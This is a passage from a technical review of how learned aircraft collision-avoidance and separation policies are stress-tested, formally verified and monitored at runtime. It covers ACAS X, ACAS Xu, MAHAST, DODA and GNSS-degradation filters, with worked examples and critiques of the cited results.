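
The choice of units can change which run scores highest. With distances in nautical miles and no bonus, the harmless run would score −1.4, higher than both failures, so training would not steer the learner towards causing one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) avoids this in its aircraft example with an infinite penalty for any run that ends without a failure.

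### Near-collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that engineers computed in advance, so it isn't a learned policy. But the search requires only the system's inputs and outputs, so it would work the same way on a neural network.

The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program whose internal state the learner could not read. The learner therefore chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so the learner could return to a promising moment and try new continuations, and engineers could replay any failure it found.

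Each search started with two aircraft in positions drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. The learner chose how the pilots would fly when they had no advisory to follow. Sensors were perfect, and pilots obeyed every advisory, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. A near mid-air collision meant that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other laterally and 100 feet vertically.

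With 2,000 attempts per encounter, the search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters. Lee and colleagues gave random simulation the same computing time, and it found none. In one of the failures, an aircraft received an advisory to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot reacted, so it began its climb from below the other aircraft.

Searches with three aircraft found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, all three aircraft received the same target climb rate and drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. ACAS X aircraft coordinate in pairs on which one climbs and which descends, and the pairs had exchanged conflicting messages. A test with two aircraft could not have revealed this problem, which the developers already knew about and were working on.

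The 18% isn't a failure rate, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the learner's objective was to cause it. The search may also have missed failures in the remaining 82 encounters, so they can't be counted as safe.

"Likely" also means likely according to the disturbance model. In some of the failures, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards passing traffic. Lee and colleagues think these are even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots receive a traffic alert well before the first advisory and the simulator left these alerts out. Conversely, if a disturbance model underestimates how common a mistake is, the search will rank the resulting failures too low.

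Testers can estimate a failure rate with importance sampling, which *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes as biasing the simulator towards dangerous encounters. They then correct for the bias. For example, if late turns are 100 times as common in the simulator as in real traffic, each failure that follows a late turn counts as one hundredth of a failure.

Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and rewarded the learner for making only one of them fail. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 runs in which ACAS X had a near mid-air collision and TCAS did not. The reverse search, for runs in which only TCAS failed, found 39. This comparison could also test a new version of a learned policy by finding traffic that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

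### Hostile aircraft against a learned policy

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) adapted the method to learned separation with a framework called MAHAST (Multi-Agent Hybrid Adaptive Stress Testing). Guo's dissertation, *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance*, presents MAHAST together with SESAME and a runtime safety module, DODA.

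The policy under test was DD-MARL, a 2019 design by Brittain and Wei that gives only speed advice. In each BlueSky run, 30 Airbus A320s flew through a sector with two crossing routes, entering four to six minutes apart. A failure was a loss of separation (less than 3 nautical miles), although the paper sometimes calls it a collision.

MAHAST searches in three ways:

- The dynamic search trains a neural network to fly one, two or five of the aircraft. These hostile aircraft stay on their routes and can only slow down, hold speed or accelerate, every 12 seconds.
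- The static search leaves every aircraft to the tested policy and changes the speed limits of the aircraft before each test.
- The hybrid search changes the minimum speed, the number of hostile aircraft and their actions.

The static search uses Bayesian optimisation. From the settings tried so far, it estimates the number of failures μ(*x*) at each untried setting *x* and the uncertainty σ(*x*) of that estimate. It then tries the setting with the highest value of

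$$\mu(x) + k\,\sigma(x)$$

A larger *k* sends the search to less familiar settings. Guo and colleagues compared each search with random choices and counted the aircraft that lost separation:

| Search | Failed aircraft per run, MAHAST | Failed aircraft per run, random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, 1 hostile aircraft | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| Dynamic, 2 hostile aircraft | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| Dynamic, 5 hostile aircraft | 5.30 | 5.20 |
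| Static, minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Static, minimum and maximum speed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Hybrid | 7.00 | 4.80 |

The dynamic figures are averages over 200 runs. The others are the worst result that each search found.

These counts include both aircraft in a pair, and a hostile aircraft leaves the test after its first loss of separation. A single trained hostile aircraft therefore caused the policy to lose separation in roughly 92% of runs, compared with about 52% for one that changed speed at random. With five hostile aircraft, training made almost no difference.

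In another set of tests, some aircraft lost communication and held their speed. In the runs with one of these and one hostile aircraft, the aircraft holding its speed lost separation from an aircraft using the policy about half the time, roughly as often as an aircraft flying at random did in the earlier test. This is more worrying than the success of the hostile aircraft, because traffic at constant speed is common and easy to predict. The policy may have learned to depend on its neighbours to make room.

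Guo and colleagues describe the failures only by which aircraft were involved. Most were between a hostile aircraft and one using the policy, but some were knock-on failures between two aircraft that both used it. In nine of the 12 tests with lost communication, the trained hostile aircraft caused more knock-on failures than random flying did.

MAHAST leaves out the part of adaptive stress testing that favours likely failures. With *d* as the distance in nautical miles to the closest aircraft, its reward is

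$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < 3 \\ \alpha + \delta d & \text{if } 3 \le d < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward depends on how close the hostile aircraft gets but not on how probable its speed changes are. An aircraft that alternately brakes and accelerates for ten minutes receives the same reward as one that makes a single plausible mistake, if they get equally close. Adding the logarithm of each speed change's probability, estimated from recorded flights, would restore the missing term.

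It is also unclear how many of the failures the policy could have avoided. The static search could raise the minimum speed to 280 knots and lower the maximum to 300, which would leave a policy with speed control a range of only 20 knots. Guo and colleagues don't report which limits produced the worst results.

A simple test could distinguish failures caused by bad decisions from unavoidable ones. In the last two minutes before a failure, an aircraft makes ten decisions with three options each, so a tester could simulate all 59,049 possible sequences. If none keeps the aircraft apart, either the policy made its mistake earlier or the failure was unavoidable.

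### Sorting failures into types

A successful search can produce hundreds of failures, too many to examine one at a time. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, sorted them with grammar-based decision trees. Each branch can test a property of the whole encounter, such as whether an advisory was active at some point while the vertical rate was below 2, instead of comparing one number with a threshold.

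The grammar is a set of rules for building such statements from measurements, comparisons and phrases such as "at some point" and "at all times". At each branch, an evolutionary search tries many statements, recombines the best ones and looks for the lowest value of

$$f(e) = w_1 I_G + w_2 N_e$$

$I_G$ is low when the statement *e* separates failures cleanly from safe encounters, and $N_e$ measures the statement's length. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much accuracy the analyst will give up for a shorter statement. Each leaf of the finished tree is a category, described by the answers along the path to it.

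Lee and colleagues applied this to 10,000 simulated encounters from the stress testing of an ACAS X prototype, of which 863 were near mid-air collisions. Each encounter had 77 measurements per second for 50 seconds. One tree produced 16 categories, six of them for near mid-air collisions. The paper describes three of the six:

- One aircraft accelerates vertically towards the other just before they pass, too late for any advisory to help.
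- The aircraft cross in altitude without an advisory, then manoeuvre back towards each other.
- The aircraft cross in altitude while a pilot is still reacting to an advisory, which then brings them closer together.

Developers can treat these differently. Better timing of advisories might help with the last type, but probably not with the first.

The best version of the method classified 95.9% of the test encounters correctly, but labelling every encounter safe would score 91.4%. The comparison with ordinary decision trees is more informative. Averaged over the two classes, the grammar-based trees classified 90.5% of encounters correctly and the ordinary trees 80.8%.

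The category of last-second manoeuvres contained only two encounters. This may be partly because the formula for $I_G$ gives both sides of a split equal weight whatever their size, so splitting off two failures can score as well as splitting off 200. The size of a category also reflects what the search was set to look for, so it doesn't show how common that type of failure would be in real traffic.

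Testers could use the same method to sort MAHAST's failures. A useful category might be "at some point, the aircraft ahead slowed while the one behind was accelerating". They could then generate new traffic that fits this description and check whether the policy usually fails in it.

### Checking every input in a region

A proof can rule out failures that no search has found. Much of this work on aircraft started with the ACAS Xu networks. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones, advises a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or no action, labelled "clear of conflict". In *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, Perotto calculates that the table for horizontal manoeuvres covers about 472 million situations.

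The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate them, which reduced the size to about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

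*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that checks such a network over a whole region of inputs. Each network has 300 internal nodes that compute max(0, *x*), a function called ReLU, so each node either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once the solver assigns one of these two behaviours to every node, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and the standard simplex method can determine whether any input breaks the rule.

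Consider a network with two such nodes:

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

Suppose the rule is that *y* stays below 0.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 0.4. If only the first node is active, *y* equals *x* and can't exceed 0.4. If only the second is active, *y* also equals *x* and is at most zero. If both or neither are active, *x* and *y* are both zero. These four cases cover every *x* in the range, so the rule holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

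A network with 300 ReLU nodes has 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to try. Reluplex avoids most of them by temporarily allowing the values before and after a ReLU to be inconsistent. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a node into its two cases only after five failed repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to resolve all the others.

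They tested ten rules:

| Rule | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Refuted for 35, proved for 1 |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
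| The same when the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the ownship | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four rules for particular situations, such as "strong right" for a nearby intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | All proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

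When the solver refutes a rule, it produces an input that breaks the rule. The developers accepted 35 of the 36 refutations because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even for distant intruders. The last refutation confirmed a difference between the network and the table that had already appeared in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The exact wording of a rule determines what a proof of it shows. The rule about an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. At those speeds, the aircraft meet in less than a second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second could hardly change the outcome. The proof therefore shows that the networks react sensibly, but not that they do so early enough to avoid a collision.

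In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested for safety more directly. They worked out where each advisory is safe to give, approximated these regions with straight lines and used Reluplex to search for cases where a network gives an advisory outside its safe region. They found thousands of unsafe examples in networks for a simplified collision avoidance system.

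### From one decision to a whole flight

Closed-loop verification extends the proof from single decisions to a whole flight, so it must model how the aircraft move and how the network responds at each decision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, starting with every situation in which the aircraft were within 500 feet laterally with no vertical separation left. They stepped back one second at a time, keeping only earlier situations in which the network would have given the advice that led to the next one. An ordinary encounter can end in a near mid-air collision if and only if one of these chains reaches back to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system switches on.

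To keep the number of situations finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. They also made the conditions easy for the system, with perfect sensors, an ownship that followed advice immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

The method found failures within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding, and the original networks failed too. In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. A comparison of collision rates with and without the system could easily hide this kind of failure, because the system would prevent more collisions than it caused.

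Random simulation was much less informative. In 150 million runs with both aircraft at the same altitude, about one in 88,000 ended in a near mid-air collision. The backward search found a failure with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second, but the fastest ownship in the simulated failures flew at 452. Someone relying on the simulations might have concluded that drones flying faster than that were safe.

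Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million checks and about 32 minutes. But that range starts at 592 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. They found a failure in the original networks at 964 feet per second.

The proof also checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds can close by more than 2,000 feet in that time, and the forbidden zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. With that extension, their proof would apply to an aircraft that used the same rounding in flight.

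Other whole-flight proofs also depend on simplifications. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved safety for two publicly available systems modelled loosely on early versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) used similar networks for climbs and descents to develop guarantees about the probability of failure. Such guarantees suit a system that can't be safe in every case.

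*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proved that the "do not climb" and "do not descend" advice from vertical collision avoidance networks was safe, taking under half an hour for each. For other advice, it found an unsafe reversal, in which a network first advised the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then to descend at that rate. In a separate airship experiment, a controller that performed very well on average was unsafe in large parts of its input space because of wind gusts that ordinary tests had missed.

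### What current solvers can handle

A solver needs only the finished weights, so it works the same way on ACAS Xu's networks as on policies trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers can compare an ACAS Xu network with its table, but a policy such as D2MAV-A has no reference answers, so somebody has to write down what it must never do for the solver to check.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that the most mature tools check single decisions. These include Marabou, which succeeded Reluplex and can also handle the convolutional networks common in image processing. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex itself to such networks. Proofs over many steps take far more computation, and the survey lists systems with several agents among the open problems.

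Many current tools calculate limits on a network's output and avoid working through cases where they can. Take

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

with *x* between −1 and 1. Each term can reach 1, so a quick calculation gives an upper limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the terms are never both positive. To prove that *y* stays below 1.5, the tool splits the range at zero. In each half, one term is always zero and the limit falls to 1. Splitting makes the limits tighter, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

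*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to apply one of these tools to a controller. The tool computes an enclosure containing every state the system could reach one step after starting anywhere in a region. Repeating this extends the proof to later steps, but each enclosure also includes some states the system can't reach, and the excess tends to accumulate. Eventually the enclosure may include collision states even though the real system is safe.

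Published tests are therefore still small. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes a simplified six-variable model of an aircraft's attitude, followed for ten steps of 0.1 seconds. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses nine standard benchmarks. In one, a network with 220 internal nodes controls a vehicle's position and attitude for two seconds. By comparison, a 20-minute flight under D2MAV-A involves 100 decisions for each aircraft.

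Network size may be less of an obstacle to verifying D2MAV-A than its attention mechanism, which is harder to analyse because it multiplies inputs together and uses exponentials. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for solvers like Reluplex at a few thousand nodes, and the two final layers of D2MAV-A have 512 nodes. The paper adds that these solvers need full access to the weights.

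With a single intruder, however, the attention weight is always 1, so this difficulty disappears. A good first check would be whether the policy ever accelerates towards a slower aircraft 3 to 5 miles ahead on the same route. If the remaining layers use ReLU or another function that the solver supports, existing tools might settle this quickly. The answer would cover every combination of speeds and positions in the region, but it would no longer apply once a third aircraft appeared.

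Testers can also combine search and proof. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the starting situations of a camera-guided system into cells and simulates many samples from each. If any sample fails, the whole cell counts as unsafe. Only the remaining cells then need the computationally intensive proof. For a pair of aircraft under D2MAV-A, the result would be a map of starting distances and speeds, with each cell labelled safe, unsafe or undecided.

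## Checks that run beside the model during operation

Even a thoroughly tested policy will eventually encounter traffic that no test covered. A runtime monitor can then flag or replace a doubtful decision. Unlike the live explanations described earlier, which give reasons for the advice, a monitor indicates whether to trust it.

### What a monitor can measure

When a policy issues an instruction, nobody yet knows how it will turn out, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signals:

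| Signal | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | How evenly the policy divides probability among the actions, or how often repeated passes disagree | Several actions may be equally safe |
| Distance from the training data | How far the current traffic lies outside what the policy trained on | A policy can cope with new traffic and fail in familiar traffic |
| Expected future reward | The value estimate that many policies produce alongside the action | The reward covers more than safety |
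| Consistency | Whether the action changes when the inputs move slightly | A policy can be consistently wrong |

The usual measure of spread is entropy:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

When a policy chooses among three actions, its entropy is 0.11 if one action has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each, and 1.10 if all three are equally likely. In light traffic, high entropy may only mean that every action is safe. Low entropy doesn't prove safety either, because a network can give the wrong action a probability of 98%.

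Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple check of how far an input lies from the training data, for a network that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image. They recorded the brightness, saturation and two other properties of every training image, and flagged any new image with an extreme value for at least one of them. A separation policy could have the same kind of check on the number of aircraft, their spacing and their closing speeds. Checking one property at a time would miss traffic in which every value is ordinary but the combination is new. Dario and colleagues also caution that an unfamiliar input is only a rough sign that the model will make an error.

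Evidence from another field suggests that a policy's own outputs can be poor predictors of danger. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) studied agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. It scored each signal by the probability that the signal ranks a decision leading to a collision as riskier than one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Signals from the policies scored between 0.301 and 0.673, and those below 0.5 tended to rank the safer decisions as riskier. For decisions made before the agent got stuck, a depth sensor scored 0.714 to 0.851, while the policy signals reached at most 0.645.

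A monitor can calculate how close two aircraft will come if both continue on their current tracks, without using the policy. Any signal taken from inside the network should outperform this simple calculation before anyone relies on it.

### Warning about an action or replacing it

A monitor that only warns leaves the decision to a controller. False alarms distract the controller, and warnings help only if there is time to act on them. A monitor can instead replace the model's action without waiting for the controller, but then its mistakes lead directly to wrong manoeuvres. It also needs a better action to substitute, and finding one is often harder than detecting the problem.

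Replacing a network's wrong answer is simplest when a correct one already exists. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with networks that compress the tables of two simplified collision avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran every situation in the tables through the networks and stored the table's advice wherever a network disagreed. During operation, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest table entry. If that entry is in the stored list, the software uses the stored advice. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer.

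The networks were right for 99.65% of entries in the turning system and 97.77% in the climbing one, and the stored lists corrected the rest. A lookup and a network pass together took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, while such systems update about once a second. Without the correction, even these few errors could matter a great deal. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that other networks matched the ACAS Xu tables in only about 57% to 70% of the situations that call for a manoeuvre.

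The guarantee is that the advice matches the table at its grid points. It doesn't cover errors in the table or the effect of rounding between grid points. D2MAV-A has no such table, so a monitor has to check each decision another way.

### DODA: voting over disturbed copies

*Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) presents such a module for D2MAV-A, called DODA after its two parts, dropout and data augmentation. The module requires no further training and deals with two kinds of uncertainty.

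Dropout addresses uncertainty about the model, which arises when training has not settled how the network should respond. On each pass, the software switches off a random 20% of the nodes in two of the network's layers. If the training data strongly supported an action, most of the thinned networks should still choose it. The software makes *n* = 5 passes and records how often each action comes up:

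$$P(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[a^i = a\big]$$

It then draws the final action at random according to these shares.

Data augmentation addresses uncertainty about the inputs, such as sensor errors. The software scales every input to lie between 0 and 1, makes *m* = 5 copies, and adds a random error of up to 0.1 in either direction. The policy chooses an action for each copy, and the most common choice wins:

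$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[a(\hat s_j) = a\big]$$

The full module combines the two parts by making five dropout passes for each of the five copies, drawing one action per copy, and taking a vote. If three copies produce "decelerate" and two produce "hold", the aircraft decelerates.

The errors are large. For an input that ranges from 0 to 100 nautical miles, an error of 0.1 is 10 nautical miles, more than three times the required separation. Separate errors on related inputs can also produce impossible traffic situations, as in Kernel-SHAP.

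A more basic problem is that the repeated dropout passes, as described, have no effect on the choice of action. Suppose dropout leads the network to decelerate on 30% of passes. The software then decelerates 30% of the time, whether it runs one pass or runs five and picks one of the answers at random. The extra passes would be useful for measuring disagreement, but DODA doesn't use them for that and never raises an alarm.

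### Three unfamiliar airspaces

Guo and colleagues trained D2MAV-A in a simple simulated airspace, A, and tested it without retraining in three more complex ones, B, C and D. Each setting had 50 runs in BlueSky. The score is the average number of aircraft that left without a loss of separation, here less than 3 nautical miles. With aircraft entering three to six minutes apart, as in training, the results were:

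| Airspace | No module | Noisy copies only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

Every version beat the unprotected policy in every airspace, but the full module was never the best, and in C and D it was the worst of the three. Noisy copies did best in B, and dropout did best in C and D. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

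Guo and colleagues then compared the full module with the unprotected policy in denser traffic (2.6 to 3 minutes apart) and lighter traffic (6 to 10 minutes apart):

| Airspace | Dense, no module | Dense, both parts | Light, no module | Light, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 22.60 | 26.40 | 27.40 | 27.83 |
| C | 18.80 | 29.20 | 28.00 | 30.00 |
| D | 20.87 | 24.40 | 26.17 | 26.80 |

The paper doesn't state how many aircraft entered each run, but it was probably 30, given the scores of 30.00 and the use of 30 aircraft in the earlier D2MAV-A tests. If so, the module cut the number of aircraft losing separation in dense traffic from 11.2 to 0.8 per run in C, but only from 9.1 to 5.6 in D. The module made the policy less unsafe in these airspaces, which the policy had not trained on, but almost one aircraft in five would still lose separation in D, far too many for any real use.

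It is also unclear why the noisy copies helped. The tests changed the routes and the traffic density, but Guo and colleagues don't describe adding sensor errors, so the gain isn't evidence of resistance to such errors. Voting may smooth out abrupt changes in the policy's behaviour that suit only airspace A.

The same 25 passes could also be used to trigger a warning. The decision is stable if 24 of them agree, but a split of 13 for accelerating and 12 for decelerating is worth checking. Guo and colleagues could test this by recording the split at every decision and checking whether disagreement increases in the minutes before a loss of separation.

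### Filtering the action or the input

DODA treats errors as random. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) considered the errors that would hide danger most effectively. Tall buildings and deliberate interference can degrade satellite navigation, which may make a drone appear further away than it is. Zongo and Wei compared two remedies for the same trained policy, which chooses each second whether a drone slows down, holds its speed or accelerates.

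Both remedies start by working out the most dangerous traffic that would be consistent with the reported positions and speeds. They move each pair of aircraft towards each other by the largest error the designers consider possible, and adjust the speeds so that the gap closes faster. They differ in what they do next:

- Action filtering lets the policy decide from the reported data, then checks its action against the worst case and replaces it if it fails a safety rule.
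- Observation filtering gives the worst case to the policy as its input and accepts whatever action it chooses.

The safety rule is a control-barrier condition. It gives each traffic situation a safety margin and limits how quickly that margin may shrink. For two aircraft, the margin is

$$h(s) = \big(\lVert r\rVert^2 - D^2\big) + \alpha\, r^{\top} v_{\text{rel}}$$

where *r* is the position of one aircraft relative to the other, $v_{\text{rel}}$ is its relative velocity, and *D* is the required 100 metres. The first part is positive when the aircraft are more than 100 metres apart. The second is negative when they are closing, and α sets how much that counts. The condition is

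$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_k)$$

With Zongo and Wei's γ of 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most 20% per second. If the margin starts at or above zero and every step meets the condition, it cannot become negative.

Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres per second is 250 metres behind one flying at 10, and α is 5 seconds. The margin is 52,500 − 25,000 = 27,500, so it must be at least 22,000 a second later. If the rear drone holds its speed, the margin falls to 19,900, which breaks the rule. If it slows by one speed step, 2.57 metres per second, the margin falls only to about 23,800, so the filter would replace "hold" with "decelerate".

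### When the assumed error is too small or too large

Zongo and Wei simulated about 65 drones per episode in BlueSky, with 100 episodes per setting. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres of each other. This is also their required separation, so this report treats these events as losses of separation. The degradation level *R* runs from 0 (perfect navigation) to 1, where position errors reach 60 metres in each horizontal direction and speed errors reach 2 metres per second.

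Action filtering made no measurable difference, whatever error the designers assumed. Observation filtering worked well when they assumed a level of 0.7, or errors of up to 42 metres:

| Actual degradation | Near mid-air collisions per episode, no filter | With observation filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
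| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

When the filter was set for an assumed level of only 0.1, near mid-air collisions were almost as frequent as without it once the actual level reached 0.25. When it was set for 1.0, it reacted to dangers that didn't exist, and with perfect navigation there were more near mid-air collisions than without a filter. A drone that brakes unnecessarily can, for example, get in the way of the one behind it.

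Even at a setting of 0.7, the filter seems to add events when navigation is perfect, with 0.08 per episode against 0.02 without it. Over 100 episodes, that is only eight events against two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time if the filter made no difference. If the difference is real, it matters because navigation is usually good. The filter prevents 0.30 events per episode at a degradation of 0.5 and adds 0.06 at zero, so leaving it on permanently would reduce events overall only if more than one episode in six were that badly degraded. Switching it on only when the receiver reports a poor signal would avoid most of the added events, but wouldn't help against interference designed to go unnoticed.

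Zongo and Wei attribute the gap between the two methods to their different time horizons. The barrier condition covers a single second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes over a longer period, so replacing one action can disrupt the sequence. This explanation is plausible, but they applied a hand-designed rule to a policy trained without it, and they note that rules learned together with the policy have done better elsewhere.

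They also report that observation filtering works equally well for every α from 1 to 20 seconds, and present this as robustness. But the formulas that produce the corrected input don't contain α, so changing it can't affect the result. Action filtering does use α, and its performance got worse as α increased. This may be partly because the supposed worst case is no longer the worst when α is large. With α at 20 seconds, two drones 150 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second have a margin of −47,500. Moving them 84 metres closer and raising their closing speed, as the filter does, gives about −35,700, which counts as less dangerous under the rule.

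The one advantage action filtering retains is that a regulator can check a written rule. Zongo and Wei suggest that its formal guarantee might justify using it where certification requires proof. In their simulations, however, near mid-air collisions continued even when the filter allowed for the largest possible errors, so the conditions for the guarantee can't always have held. One likely reason is that the filter's one-second prediction treats the other aircraft's speed as constant, although that aircraft is also running the policy and may change speed.

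### A falling value estimate

The value estimate predicts the total future reward from the current situation:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and is unrelated to the γ in the barrier condition. The Project Bluebird teaching case, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, suggests showing this estimate to the supervising controller, because a sudden drop may mean the situation is getting worse. It adds that a low value only means the agent predicts less reward, and that the link to safety would need testing.

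Under D2MAV's reward, an aircraft can have a low value while it is completely safe. Ignoring the discount, an aircraft that follows another at 9 miles for 20 steps, or four minutes, loses 1.1, which is more than the penalty for a step of lost separation. An aircraft about to pass within a mile of another might lose the same amount. Bluebird's reward also penalises leaving the planned route, so a harmless detour could lower its value.

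The estimate can also fail to drop when something is wrong. It is learned from the same simulated traffic as the policy, so both may be wrong about the same unfamiliar situation. If a radar feed freezes, the estimate stays steady because its inputs do not change.

### Separating safety from efficiency

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, removed one source of confusion by training two networks. One estimates future safety penalties (−1 for a collision and −0.5 for a loss of separation), and the other estimates the reward for reaching the destination quickly. For action *u* in situation *x*, the total value is

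$$Q(x,u) = Q_{\text{goal}}(x,u) + Q_{\text{safety}}(x,u)$$

The agent discards every action whose safety value is below the average for the current situation, then picks the remaining action with the highest total. It flies one aircraft through simulated two-dimensional traffic in which all other aircraft keep a fixed heading and speed.

In 500 runs with ten other routes, the split design had a collision rate of 2.0%, compared with 11.8% for an agent with one combined value and the same inputs. With five routes, the rates were 0.6% and 7.0%. The agent with the split design took about 50% longer to reach its destination.

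Because the cut-off is an average, the agent discards at least one action even when all are safe, unless they all score the same, and keeps at least one even when all are dangerous. The rule is therefore a way of choosing actions, whereas a monitor would need a fixed threshold to raise an alarm.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the safety value with two situations. One is clear of traffic and scores 0.1352, and the other has aircraft close by and scores −0.0013. They call this an accurate measure of safety. The scores are in the right order, but their sizes are wrong. The safety reward is never positive, so a correct estimate can't be above zero, and −0.0013 would mean that almost no penalty lies ahead despite the nearby aircraft.

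Even a perfect safety value wouldn't be a probability of collision. Without a discount, a value of −0.1 could mean a 10% chance of a collision or a 20% chance of a loss of separation. With a discount, it could also mean a higher chance of either event further in the future.

The gap between the safety network's scores for different actions may be more informative than the level of those scores. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who slightly altered the agent's inputs only when the network strongly preferred one action to another. Attacking about a quarter of the steps caused as many collisions as attacking all of them. A large gap therefore marked the moments when a wrong choice mattered most, as a warning should. An attacker with access to the same signal could also use it to time attacks.

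### Turning a score into a calibrated warning

A risk score is calibrated if, for example, the event follows about 10% of the times the score reads 10%. Value estimates and safety values are not guaranteed to be calibrated, so an analyst has to check them against outcomes.

An analyst can also build a separate risk estimate for a finished policy. *DUGM-R* (2026) froze a ground-robot policy, ran it for 50,000 simulated episodes and trained a new network to predict which situations led to a collision within a set time. The paper notes that even this direct prediction is only an uncalibrated score. For a separation policy, the analyst would run the frozen network in BlueSky and record which situations led to a loss of separation within, say, two minutes.

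Conformal prediction can set an alarm threshold with a known miss rate. Suppose an analyst simulates 99 flights that end in a loss of separation, records the highest risk score each flight reaches while there is still time to act, and sets the alarm at the fifth-lowest of these scores. A new flight heading for a loss of separation then has at most a 5% chance of staying below the threshold. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to calibrate warnings for test pilots to abandon a manoeuvre.

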